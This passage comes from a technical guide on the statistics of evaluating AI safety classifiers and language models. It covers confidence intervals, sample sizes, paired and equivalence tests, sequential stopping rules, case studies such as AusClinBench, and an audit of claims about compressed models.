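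Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their target coverage at every test size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single accuracy score. Their Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests when the true accuracies clustered in one region, but this problem shrank quickly as the tests grew.

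The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all possible accuracies, but the normal approximation does worst near 100%, where good classifiers score. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports simulations with a true accuracy of 95%. With 20 items, the normal approximation's intervals contained the true value about 66% of the time (an exact calculation gives 64%). With 10 items, they contained it 40% of the time.

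Most of these misses come from perfect scores. A classifier with a true accuracy of 95% gets all 10 items right 60% of the time, and each time the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, which excludes the true value.

The Wilson interval is imperfect too. In Anglin's simulations, it contained the true accuracy only 89% of the time in the worst case, which had 11 items and a true accuracy of 95%. Anglin prefers the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two correct and two incorrect answers to the data and then applies the normal formula. This method is more cautious about high scores. At a threshold of 90%, even a classifier that answered every item correctly would need at least 44 items to pass. Either method is reasonable, but the evaluator should choose one before seeing the score. Otherwise, they could pick whichever method lets a result near the threshold pass.

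### Precision, recall and F1

Tests often look larger than they are because precision and recall use only some of the items. The sample size for recall is the number of unsafe messages, and the sample size for precision is the number of flagged messages.

In the 100-message example used earlier to define these measures, 20 messages were unsafe and the classifier flagged 25.

| Measure | Result | Sample size | 95% Wilson interval |
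|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 100 | 76.7–90.7% |
| Precision | 60% | 25 | 40.7–76.6% |
| Recall | 75% | 20 | 53.1–88.8% |

If the evaluator requires a recall of 90%, no classifier can pass unless the test has at least 35 unsafe messages, however many safe messages it has. According to Anglin, measuring a recall of 90% to within 5 percentage points either way, with a 95% Agresti–Coull interval, requires 145 unsafe messages. If a fifth of the messages are unsafe, as in the example, that means labelling about 725 messages in total.

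The Wilson formula doesn't apply to F1, which isn't a simple proportion, so evaluators often use the bootstrap instead. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test results, with repeats allowed, and recalculate F1. After doing this a thousand times or more, they take the range that contains the middle 95% of the F1 scores.

The bootstrap has the same weakness as the normal approximation. If a classifier makes no mistakes on a small test, no resample will contain any either, and the interval will have zero width. Anglin simulated tests of 30 to 100 texts in which 10% were positive. The share of the bootstrap's 95% intervals for F1 that contained the true value rarely reached even 90%.

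Anglin's remedy is to add one made-up item to each of the four possible outcomes (correct flags, false alarms, misses and correct passes) before resampling, which brought coverage to about 95% in nearly all the simulations. Bowyer and colleagues instead use a Bayesian method that initially treats every mix of the four outcomes as equally likely. It also worked well with small samples.

With only 100 messages, an F1 of 0.67 has a range of about 0.51 to 0.83 under the normal approximation, which tends to give ranges that are too narrow. The result is therefore compatible with both a poor classifier and a fairly good one.

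Anglin also did an informal search for psychology articles that reported precision and recall or F1 for language models. Fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

### Related items and repeated runs

All these formulas assume that the items are independent. Ambiguous test items often aren't, because researchers tend to write many versions of the same sentence. Karamolegkou and colleagues, for example, made 1,529 sentences from 40 originals. A classifier that labels a sentence about "the man with the telescope" correctly will probably also label the same sentence about "the man with the binoculars" correctly, so the second sentence adds less information than an unrelated one would.

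A standard correction, which Anglin uses for several texts by the same writer, divides the number of items by a design effect:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(B-1)}$$

$B$ is the average number of items in a group, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results are within groups, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. Suppose the 240 items needed for a likely pass come in 24 groups of 10, and $\rho$ is 0.1. The test then provides only as much information as about 126 independent items.

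Ignoring the grouping of texts by writer can make an interval badly misleading. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per writer and a $\rho$ of about 0.11, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value only about 65% of the time. If an evaluator can label only 400 texts, taking them from many writers is much better than taking them from a few.

Running the same items again doesn't make the sample of texts larger. If a classifier labels 20 messages three times each, the evaluator has 60 labels but still only 20 messages. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a report on a classifier that chooses between varying numbers of options, handles this by resampling whole items when each has several results.

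Repeated runs can make the estimate of a model's performance on a fixed set of questions as precise as an evaluator wants, but they don't show how the model would do on other questions. In *Don't Pass@k*, for example, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ran language models up to 80 times on each question in small mathematics tests and used a Bayesian method to estimate each model's average chance of success on those questions. To learn how a classifier handles ambiguous texts in general, an evaluator needs to test it on more ambiguous texts.

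### An undecided verdict in AusClinBench

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) describes a real test that ended without a verdict. Epstein, a general practitioner in Melbourne, wrote 142 questions about current Australian medical rules, such as which vaccines are funded for whom. A response counts as correct only if it exactly matches the question's fixed answer key. He tested 28 language models between July and October 2026. The questions are meant to be clear, so the uncertainty doesn't come from ambiguous texts.

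Before running any model, Epstein wrote down a rule for deciding whether the leading model met the standard. If its whole 95% Wilson interval lay below the 90% threshold, models failed, and if the whole interval lay above it, they passed. If the interval crossed the threshold, he would write more questions.

In July, the leading model's whole interval was below 90%, so the verdict was a fail. That finding didn't last long. In September, Epstein tested newer models, and GPT-6 Astra Pro took the lead. It answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval of 87.1% to 96.0%. (The other five questions, for which the guidelines give no firm answer, are scored separately.)

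By then, Epstein had raised the threshold to 95%. The new leader's interval crosses both values, so the verdict is undecided either way.

Epstein estimates that if the model kept scoring 92.7%, it would take about 350 questions to bring the whole interval below 95%. That may be too few, because even if 92.7% is the model's true accuracy, it would score higher than that on 350 questions about half the time, and the verdict would then usually still be inconclusive. The test would need nearly 800 questions to have an 80% chance of a fail.

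Mistakes in the answer keys could also change the verdict. If one of the 127 answers marked correct were wrong, the interval would be 86.2% to 95.5%, and the verdict would still be inconclusive. If two were wrong, the interval would be 85.3% to 94.9%, and the verdict would be a fail. A pass would require 136 or 137 correct answers.

Two mistakes in the answer keys are quite plausible, because one doctor wrote all the keys and nobody has independently reviewed them. Epstein has already corrected two, though neither correction counted against the leading models. One key, on how long to give preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever, came from a 2017 review, but the guideline had changed in 2020, so 19 of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current answer. Correcting this key raised the leader's score from 126 to 127 and the estimated number of questions needed from about 205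 to about 350.

The change of threshold is harder to defend. Epstein raised it on 7 September, after seeing that month's results. He argued that an error rate of one in ten is too high for rules that decide a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. That argument is sensible, but it applied equally in July. The higher threshold made a fail more likely and a pass less likely, and Epstein discloses that a fail would have meant continuing the project.

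Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% didn't produce a conclusion, but it moved the result much closer to one. At 90%, the leader would have needed 11 more wrong answers to fail or four more correct ones to pass. At 95%, two more wrong answers would be enough for it to fail.

Epstein names two other problems with the rule. The leader is the highest scorer of 28 models, so its score is more likely than the others to be high by luck. The rule also sets no maximum number of questions, which is a problem if he checks the verdict each time he adds some.

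### What to do after an inconclusive verdict

An operator has to either use the classifier or not, even when the verdict is inconclusive. The verdict is only about what the evidence supports, but the decision also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. The operator can settle in advance what to do if the verdict is inconclusive.

When a result such as 18 out of 20 is inconclusive, the right default depends on how the classifier will be used. A platform that filters threats of violence could keep sending ambiguous messages to human reviewers until a classifier passes. With the same result, a researcher sorting old speeches by topic might use the classifier and check a random sample by hand, since a few errors would do little harm.

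The operator can also accept a higher risk of error. With an 80% interval ($z$ = 1.28), a score of 20 out of 20 has a lower limit of 92.4% and passes the 90% threshold. A classifier with a true accuracy just under 90% would then pass about 12% of the time. That could be acceptable for low-stakes uses, as long as the operator chooses the confidence level before seeing the score.

A more serious worry is that a weak system could get an inconclusive verdict instead of a fail. The classifier with a true accuracy of 80% fails the 20-item test only 37% of the time, but it would fail a 240-item test about 99% of the time. A developer who suspected their system was weak would therefore have a reason to keep the test small.

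A small test helps the developer only if an inconclusive verdict lets the system through. If a system can't be used until it passes, the developer has a reason to pay for a larger test. Bhardwaj's rule takes this approach. A set of tests passes only if every test in it passes, so one inconclusive result prevents a pass.

*Rigel-Ladon* uses a stricter rule for many of its tests. A pass still requires the whole interval to be on the safe side of the threshold, but a score on the wrong side is a fail even if the interval crosses the threshold. In the 20-item test, 16 and 17 correct answers would then be fails instead of inconclusive. This rule catches more weak classifiers, but a classifier with a true accuracy of exactly 90%, which meets the standard, would fail about 32% of the time. It seems better to keep "fail" for results that show a system is below the threshold, and to rely on the default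 action to protect people when results are inconclusive.

Publishing the interval along with the verdict also makes a low score harder to hide. Scores of 16 and 20 out of 20 are both inconclusive, but the first has an interval of 58.4% to 91.9% and the second has one of 83.9% to 100%.

Collecting more items is often the best response to an inconclusive verdict, but the usual confidence interval assumes the data are checked only once. Suppose an evaluator tests a classifier with a true accuracy just under 90% on 35 items and passes it if all its answers are correct. If it doesn't pass, they add 18 items and pass it if it made at most one mistake across all 53. Each check alone has a false-pass rate of about 2.5%, but using both raises the rate to about 4%. An evaluator who kept adding items and checking without limit would eventually get a wrong verdict on a classifier exactly at the 90% threshold.

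One solution is a test designed for repeated checks. Bhardwaj describes the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible accuracies after every item. To compare 90% with 80%, the evaluator keeps a running total, subtracting 0.118 for each correct answer and adding 0.693 for each mistake. In Bhardwaj's example, the system passes if the total falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89, and testing continues until one of these happens. According to the formulas, the test takes about 54 items on average if the true accuracy is either 90% or 80%.

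A classifier that gets its first 20 items right passes this test, although the same score is inconclusive under the Wilson rule, because a pass here establishes less. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% would pass at most about 10% of the time, but one at 87% could pass quite often. That is acceptable if 87% is accurate enough for the operator. If 90% is a firm minimum, the evaluator would have to set the lower of the test's two accuracies at 90% and the higher one above it, and 20 correct answers in a row would no longer be enough to pass.

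## Designing a comparison that can reach a verdict

Questions about robustness are usually comparisons, such as whether a classifier does worse on ambiguous texts than on clear ones, or whether a new prompt has made it worse. Both sides of a comparison have sampling error, so comparing two accuracies takes more data than estimating one.

### How many items two subsets need

Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of $p_1$ on clear texts and $p_2$ on ambiguous ones, and the evaluator tests $n$ texts of each kind. The standard error of the measured difference is

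$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

If accuracy is 90% on 199 texts of one kind and 80% on 199 texts of another, the standard errors of the two accuracies are 2.1 and 2.8 percentage points, and the standard error of their difference is 3.5. When the two accuracies have similar standard errors, measuring their difference as precisely as a single accuracy takes twice as many texts of each kind, or four times as many in total as the single accuracy needs.

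Evaluators usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. Statistical power, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it, is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. A common target is 80%, which requires about this many items in each subset:

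$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two accuracies. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% requires 199 items per subset. With 50 items in each, the test would detect that fall only about 29% of the time. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, requires 686 items per subset.

If 10% of texts are ambiguous, a random sample needs about 2,000 texts to include 199 ambiguous ones. But about 1,340 random texts, 134 of them ambiguous, would give the same power, because the roughly 1,200 clear texts would make the clear side of the comparison very precise. Enrichment reduces the number of texts the classifier has to label to 398, but somebody still has to find the ambiguous ones.

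Statistical power depends on the question being tested. Weng and colleagues calculated that their 150 clear and 150 ambiguous records gave them over 85% power to detect 5 percentage points of excess flips. The same sample sizes give only about 68% power to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%.

### Two rates that the data can't separate

Xu's three-model panel wrongly took a side on 28 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence (18.7%) and on 6 of 35 claims with too little evidence (17.1%). The rates look almost the same, and in one passage Xu concludes that the panel treats the two kinds of claim alike when deciding whether to take a side.

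The samples are too small to support that conclusion. The 95% Wilson intervals for the error rates are 13% to 26% on conflicting claims and 8% to 33% on claims with too little evidence. Combining them gives an interval for the difference that runs from 15 points lower on conflicting claims to 13 points higher. The comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a higher error rate on claims with too little evidence only if that rate was above 40%, more than twice the rate on conflicting claims.

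Testing more conflicting claims would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Even an unlimited number would lower the standard error of the difference only from 7.1 to 6.4 points. Xu used all 35 of the smaller group's claims in AVeriTeC's development set. That set had only 38 conflicting claims, so Xu took the rest from the training set, which might also have supplied more claims for the smaller group.

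Elsewhere Xu concludes, more carefully, that the evidence doesn't support treating the error as specific to conflict. That conclusion is right, since failing to find a difference is a good reason not to claim one.

### Testing the same items twice

To find out whether a change made a classifier worse, an evaluator can test the classifier on the same items before and after the change. This paired design removes the variation that comes from one sample happening to contain harder texts than the other.

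Suppose an evaluator tests a classifier on 200 items, rewrites the prompt and tests it again:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 168 | 12 |
| Wrong before | 4 | 16 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, looks only at the 16 items whose result changed. If the new prompt were no better or worse, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 is

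$$p = 2 \times \sum_{k=12}^{16}\binom{16}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{16} \approx 0.077$$

So the fall is not significant at the 5% level. Treating the paired results as two separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.22 and make the evidence look much weaker than it is.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this test to check whether making a model faster has made it less accurate. The paper estimates that ignoring the pairing typically overstates the uncertainty in such comparisons by a factor of about 2.2. In one example, there were enough questions for the paired test to show that a fall of only 0.79 points was very unlikely to be chance.

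Pairing also reduces the number of items needed. If 8% of results change and the true net fall is 4 points, a paired test needs about 390 items for 80% power, while an unpaired test needs about 1,035 items in each of two samples.

The evaluator should also choose the form of the test before seeing the results, as the 12-to-4 result shows. Kübler and colleagues test only for a fall, which halves the p-value to 0.038. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, find the exact test too cautious and prefer a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.049. All three versions are defensible, so an evaluator who saw the results first could choose one that made the fall significant or one that did not.

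Clear and ambiguous texts are different items, so they don't come in pairs. The evaluator can make pairs by rewriting each ambiguous text to have only one meaning, as Liu and colleagues did with their sentences, and by removing the contradiction from each contradictory text.

### Why "no significant fall" doesn't show robustness

A small test can miss even a large drop in accuracy, so a p-value of 0.077 doesn't show that the new prompt did no harm. If five of 20 items become wrong and none become right, accuracy drops by 25 percentage points, but the exact p-value is 0.0625, which is also above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

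Medical researchers often mistake the lack of a significant difference for evidence that two treatments are equivalent. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers made this mistake. Only 23% of the 88 reports used a suitable test with a margin set beforehand.

Research on judge models has had the same problem. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how sensitive these models are to prompt wording. An earlier version, with three judges from one company, reported no effect on factuality tasks. The later version has results from 24 judges and treats effects below 0.02 on its sensitivity score as too small to matter. Only four of the 24 estimates were that small. On three of the four kinds of task, roughly half of the tests were too weak to detect an effect of the size measured.

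### Equivalence and non-inferiority

To show that a change did no important harm, the evaluator must first choose the smallest fall in accuracy that would matter, called the margin, $m$. A non-inferiority test checks whether any fall in accuracy is smaller than $m$, while an equivalence test checks whether accuracy changed by less than $m$ in either direction. Non-inferiority is usually enough for robustness, because there is no need to rule out an improvement.

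With $b$ items that became wrong and $c$ that became right out of $n$, an approximate 90% interval for the fall is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

The change is non-inferior if the upper end of the interval is below $m$, and equivalent if the whole interval lies between $-m$ and $m$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because equivalence testing uses two one-sided tests (TOST), each with a 5% error rate.

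In the 12-to-4 example, the interval runs from 0.7 to 7.3 points. The evaluator can't conclude that the new prompt is non-inferior with a margin of 5 points, but the two prompts are equivalent with a margin of 10.

A change can therefore be both detectable and acceptable. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on English and Korean puzzles with a margin of 10 points. Twelve models met the standard for equivalence, although four of them showed a significant difference on McNemar's test, of at most 4.8 points. A 10-point margin may be fine for puzzles, but it would be generous for a filter that catches threats of violence.

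The margin can decide the verdict, so *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, a guide to drug trials, advises researchers to specify and justify it before the study. An evaluator who didn't do this can still report the smallest margin the data would support, which is 7.3 points in this example. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such a figure an exclusion bound and doesn't treat it as proof of equivalence. In one of its replications, the estimated effect was just 0.08 standard deviations, but the data could rule out only effects larger than 0.43, so the paper rightly calls the result inconclusive.

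### An audit of claims about compressed models

Developers often compress language models by storing their weights less precisely, then claim that the smaller model performs as well as the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked whether the published evidence could support such claims. Singh collected 17 claims from research papers, model descriptions and software companies' documentation, under rules fixed in advance. One proved ineligible, leaving 16.

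None of the 16 sources stated a margin. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number measured after the fact. None released item-by-item results for the tasks in question, so outside researchers could not run a paired test.

Singh then checked whether the evaluations had enough items to establish equivalence within 2 points, a margin chosen before the audit. The formula for the required number is

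$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Here $p_d$ is the share of items on which one model is right and the other wrong. None of the sources reported this share, so Singh estimated it from 1,707 public comparisons between compressed and original models, where the median was 12%. At that rate, a 2-point margin requires 1,855 items, and a 1-point margin requires four times as many.

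Five sources reported too little to assess or used a measure the formula doesn't cover. Ten of the other 11 had enough items by this standard. The exception, the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, had 1,838 items and needed 2,010. It would have had enough if 11.9% of items differed between the models instead of the assumed 13.0%. The audit's strong findings are therefore that margins and item-level data were missing.

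The size check is probably too lenient, though. Singh describes the formula as giving an equivalence test 80% power when the models are truly equal, but it gives only 60%. The formula uses 0.842, which is right for a non-inferiority test because that has only one boundary. An equivalence test has two, so the figure should be 1.282, which raises the number of items needed by 39%, from 1,855 to about 2,570. Some of the ten evaluations that passed may therefore be too small.

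Even with enough items, two models must still pass an equivalence test before they can be called equivalent. In the newer part of Singh's collection, 17% of comparisons showed equivalence within 2 points, 6% showed a significant difference, and 78% showed neither.

Singh's audit shows how much the choice of margin matters. For a while, the audit set each source's margin to the largest change that source had reported, which raised the number of undersized evaluations from one to five. Singh withdrew that analysis because those changes were measured results that no one had set as tolerances.

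### Related items

All these calculations assume independent items. Suppose the 200 items in the McNemar example are 40 texts in five versions each. The 12 items that became wrong might be four versions each of three texts, and the four that became right might all be versions of one text. The evidence would then be closer to a 3-to-1 split, which has a p-value of 0.625. The evaluator should use one version of each text or treat all versions of a text as a single unit.

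Even slight correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The paired differences within a subject typically had a correlation of 0.001. With about 859 questions per subject, that correlation makes the test equivalent to about 6,500 independent questions under the design-effect formula. For the pair with the highest correlation, 0.036, the equivalent is fewer than 400 questions.

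*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites research showing that the usual corrections for related items understate the error when there are only a few groups. It notes that test sets often draw on only 2 to 10 sources.

Repeated runs are an extreme case of related items. On one benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by the same model provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

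### Many small subsets

An evaluator may want to test separately for word-meaning ambiguities, grammatical ambiguities, vague rules and several kinds of contradiction. If ten such tests each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the ten subsets must then meet a 0.5% standard, and detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 338 items per subset instead of 199. With a fixed sample size, more comparisons make small differences harder to detect. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), the smallest difference that 100 paired observations could reliably detect was 0.28 standard deviations for a single comparison of two models and 0.48 after correction for every pairing of 37 models.

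Naming one or two main subsets in advance often takes fewer resources. A surprising result in another subset is then a reason to test that subset again on new texts.

Requiring a classifier to pass on every subset increases the risk that a good one fails. A classifier with a true accuracy of 95% has about a 78% chance of passing a 90% threshold on 240 items, but only a 61% chance of passing two such tests. Raising the chance of passing both to 80% takes about 310 items in each subset.

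### Reweighting an enriched sample

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 messages, of which 500 are unsafe. An evaluator tests the classifier on 100 unsafe messages and 100 safe ones, and it flags 90 of the unsafe ones and 10 of the safe ones. Of the 100 messages it flags, 90 are unsafe, so its precision on the test is 90%.

Precision would be far lower on the platform. Each unsafe message in the test represents 5 on the platform, and each safe one represents 95. The classifier would therefore flag about $90 \times 5 = 450$ unsafe messages and $10 \times 95 = 950$ safe ones, for a precision of 32%. The general rule is to divide each item's contribution by its probability of being in the sample.

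*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example from money-laundering detection. A program that flagged every transaction would have a precision of 33.3% on the paper's enriched test set, but 0.123% on the full data. Seven language models had a precision of 32% to 34% on the enriched set, little or no better than that program.

Reweighting corrects the estimate but leaves it uncertain. In the platform example, the Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate is 5.5% to 17.4%, and that uncertainty alone means precision could be anywhere from 21% to 46%. Reweighting is needed only for scores that combine the two subsets, not for comparing them.

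### Adding items until the verdict is clear

An evaluator who doesn't want to label hundreds of items at once can use sequential testing, which means testing in batches and stopping when the result is clear. But each extra check of an ordinary 95% interval adds to the risk of a wrong verdict.

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* shows how quickly the errors build up when two treatments are in fact equally good:

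| Number of checks, each at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

The solution is a stricter standard at each check. Pocock's method uses the same standard every time. For five equally spaced checks, it replaces the usual 1.96 standard errors with about 2.41, which keeps the total error rate at about 5%. Applied to the Wilson interval and a 90% threshold, it gives these boundaries:

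| Items tested so far | Pass with at least | Fail with at most |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 correct | 48 correct |
| 120 | 116 | 100 |
| 180 | 172 | 152 |
| 240 | 228 | 204 |
| 300 | 283 | 257 |

If the score lies between the boundaries, the evaluator tests another 60 items. If the score is still between them after 300 items, testing stops and the verdict is inconclusive. A classifier with a true accuracy of 95% would pass by the 180th item at least 45% of the time and by the 300th at least 75% of the time. It would pass a single 300-item test 88% of the time, so allowing early stopping somewhat reduces the test's power.

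O'Brien–Fleming boundaries are an alternative that is very strict at early checks and close to the ordinary standard at the end. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, using them for one early check raised the maximum sample size from 500 per group to at most 519.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's method to tests of models that read images. A test stops when a model clearly crosses a threshold, when two models are equivalent within a margin, or when a useful difference has become unlikely. Testers who accept an interval of ±2.5 points could save 80% of the cost of the full test. But the paper's experiments start with 600 items, more than most ambiguous subsets contain.

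The evaluator can also use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often they check and whenever they stop. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version, in which the interval after $n$ items extends this far on each side of the score:

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6 \times 0.05}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

This freedom requires many more test items. A classifier that made no mistakes would need about 890 to pass a 90% threshold, compared with 35 for a single Wilson interval. More refined versions of the method need fewer, but a short schedule of planned checks suits small test sets better.

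### A protocol for one ambiguous and one contradictory subset

The thresholds and margins below are examples, and an operator should set them according to how harmful each mistake would be.

1. Decide what counts as success. If "safe" and "unsafe" are the only labels, either one is defensible on a truly ambiguous text, so accuracy there means nothing. Count a success if the classifier keeps its label when the policy changes only in wording. On a contradictory text, count a success if it returns "conflicting". If the label set has no such label, add one, or write a rule for which side wins.

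2. Write down the standards before running the classifier. For example, require 90% success on each subset and allow a fall of at most 5 points compared with matching clear texts. Choose the type of interval, and decide what will happen to the classifier if the verdict is inconclusive.

3. Have people select the texts, from many sources, with one version of each. If 10% of texts are ambiguous, finding 310 ambiguous ones means reading about 3,100. Contradictory texts are easier to make, but people should check that each contradiction holds on every reasonable reading.

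4. Make a clear partner for each text. Rewrite the ambiguous text so that it has one meaning, and remove one side of the contradictory text. The partners also reveal a classifier that gets the contradictory texts right only because it answers "conflicting" too often.

5. Run a small pilot on separate texts to see how often a text and its partner get different results. With 310 pairs, a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin has 80% power if there is no true fall and no more than about 12.5% of pairs differ. If more do, collect more pairs or accept a wider margin now.

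6. Choose between one test on all 310 texts and a schedule of planned checks. An evaluator who might add texts later needs the stricter boundaries from the first check onwards.

7. Run each prompt three times and use the majority label, so that jitter has less effect. Treat the three runs as one result. Count unreadable outputs separately, and decide beforehand whether they are failures.

8. Apply the three-way rule to each subset. The classifier passes overall only if it passes on both. Then calculate the 90% interval for the fall between each subset and its partners, and compare the upper end with the margin.

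9. Publish the number of pairs in which both texts succeeded, only one did or neither did, along with the result for every item. Reweight any score that combines clear and difficult texts to match the traffic the classifier will handle.
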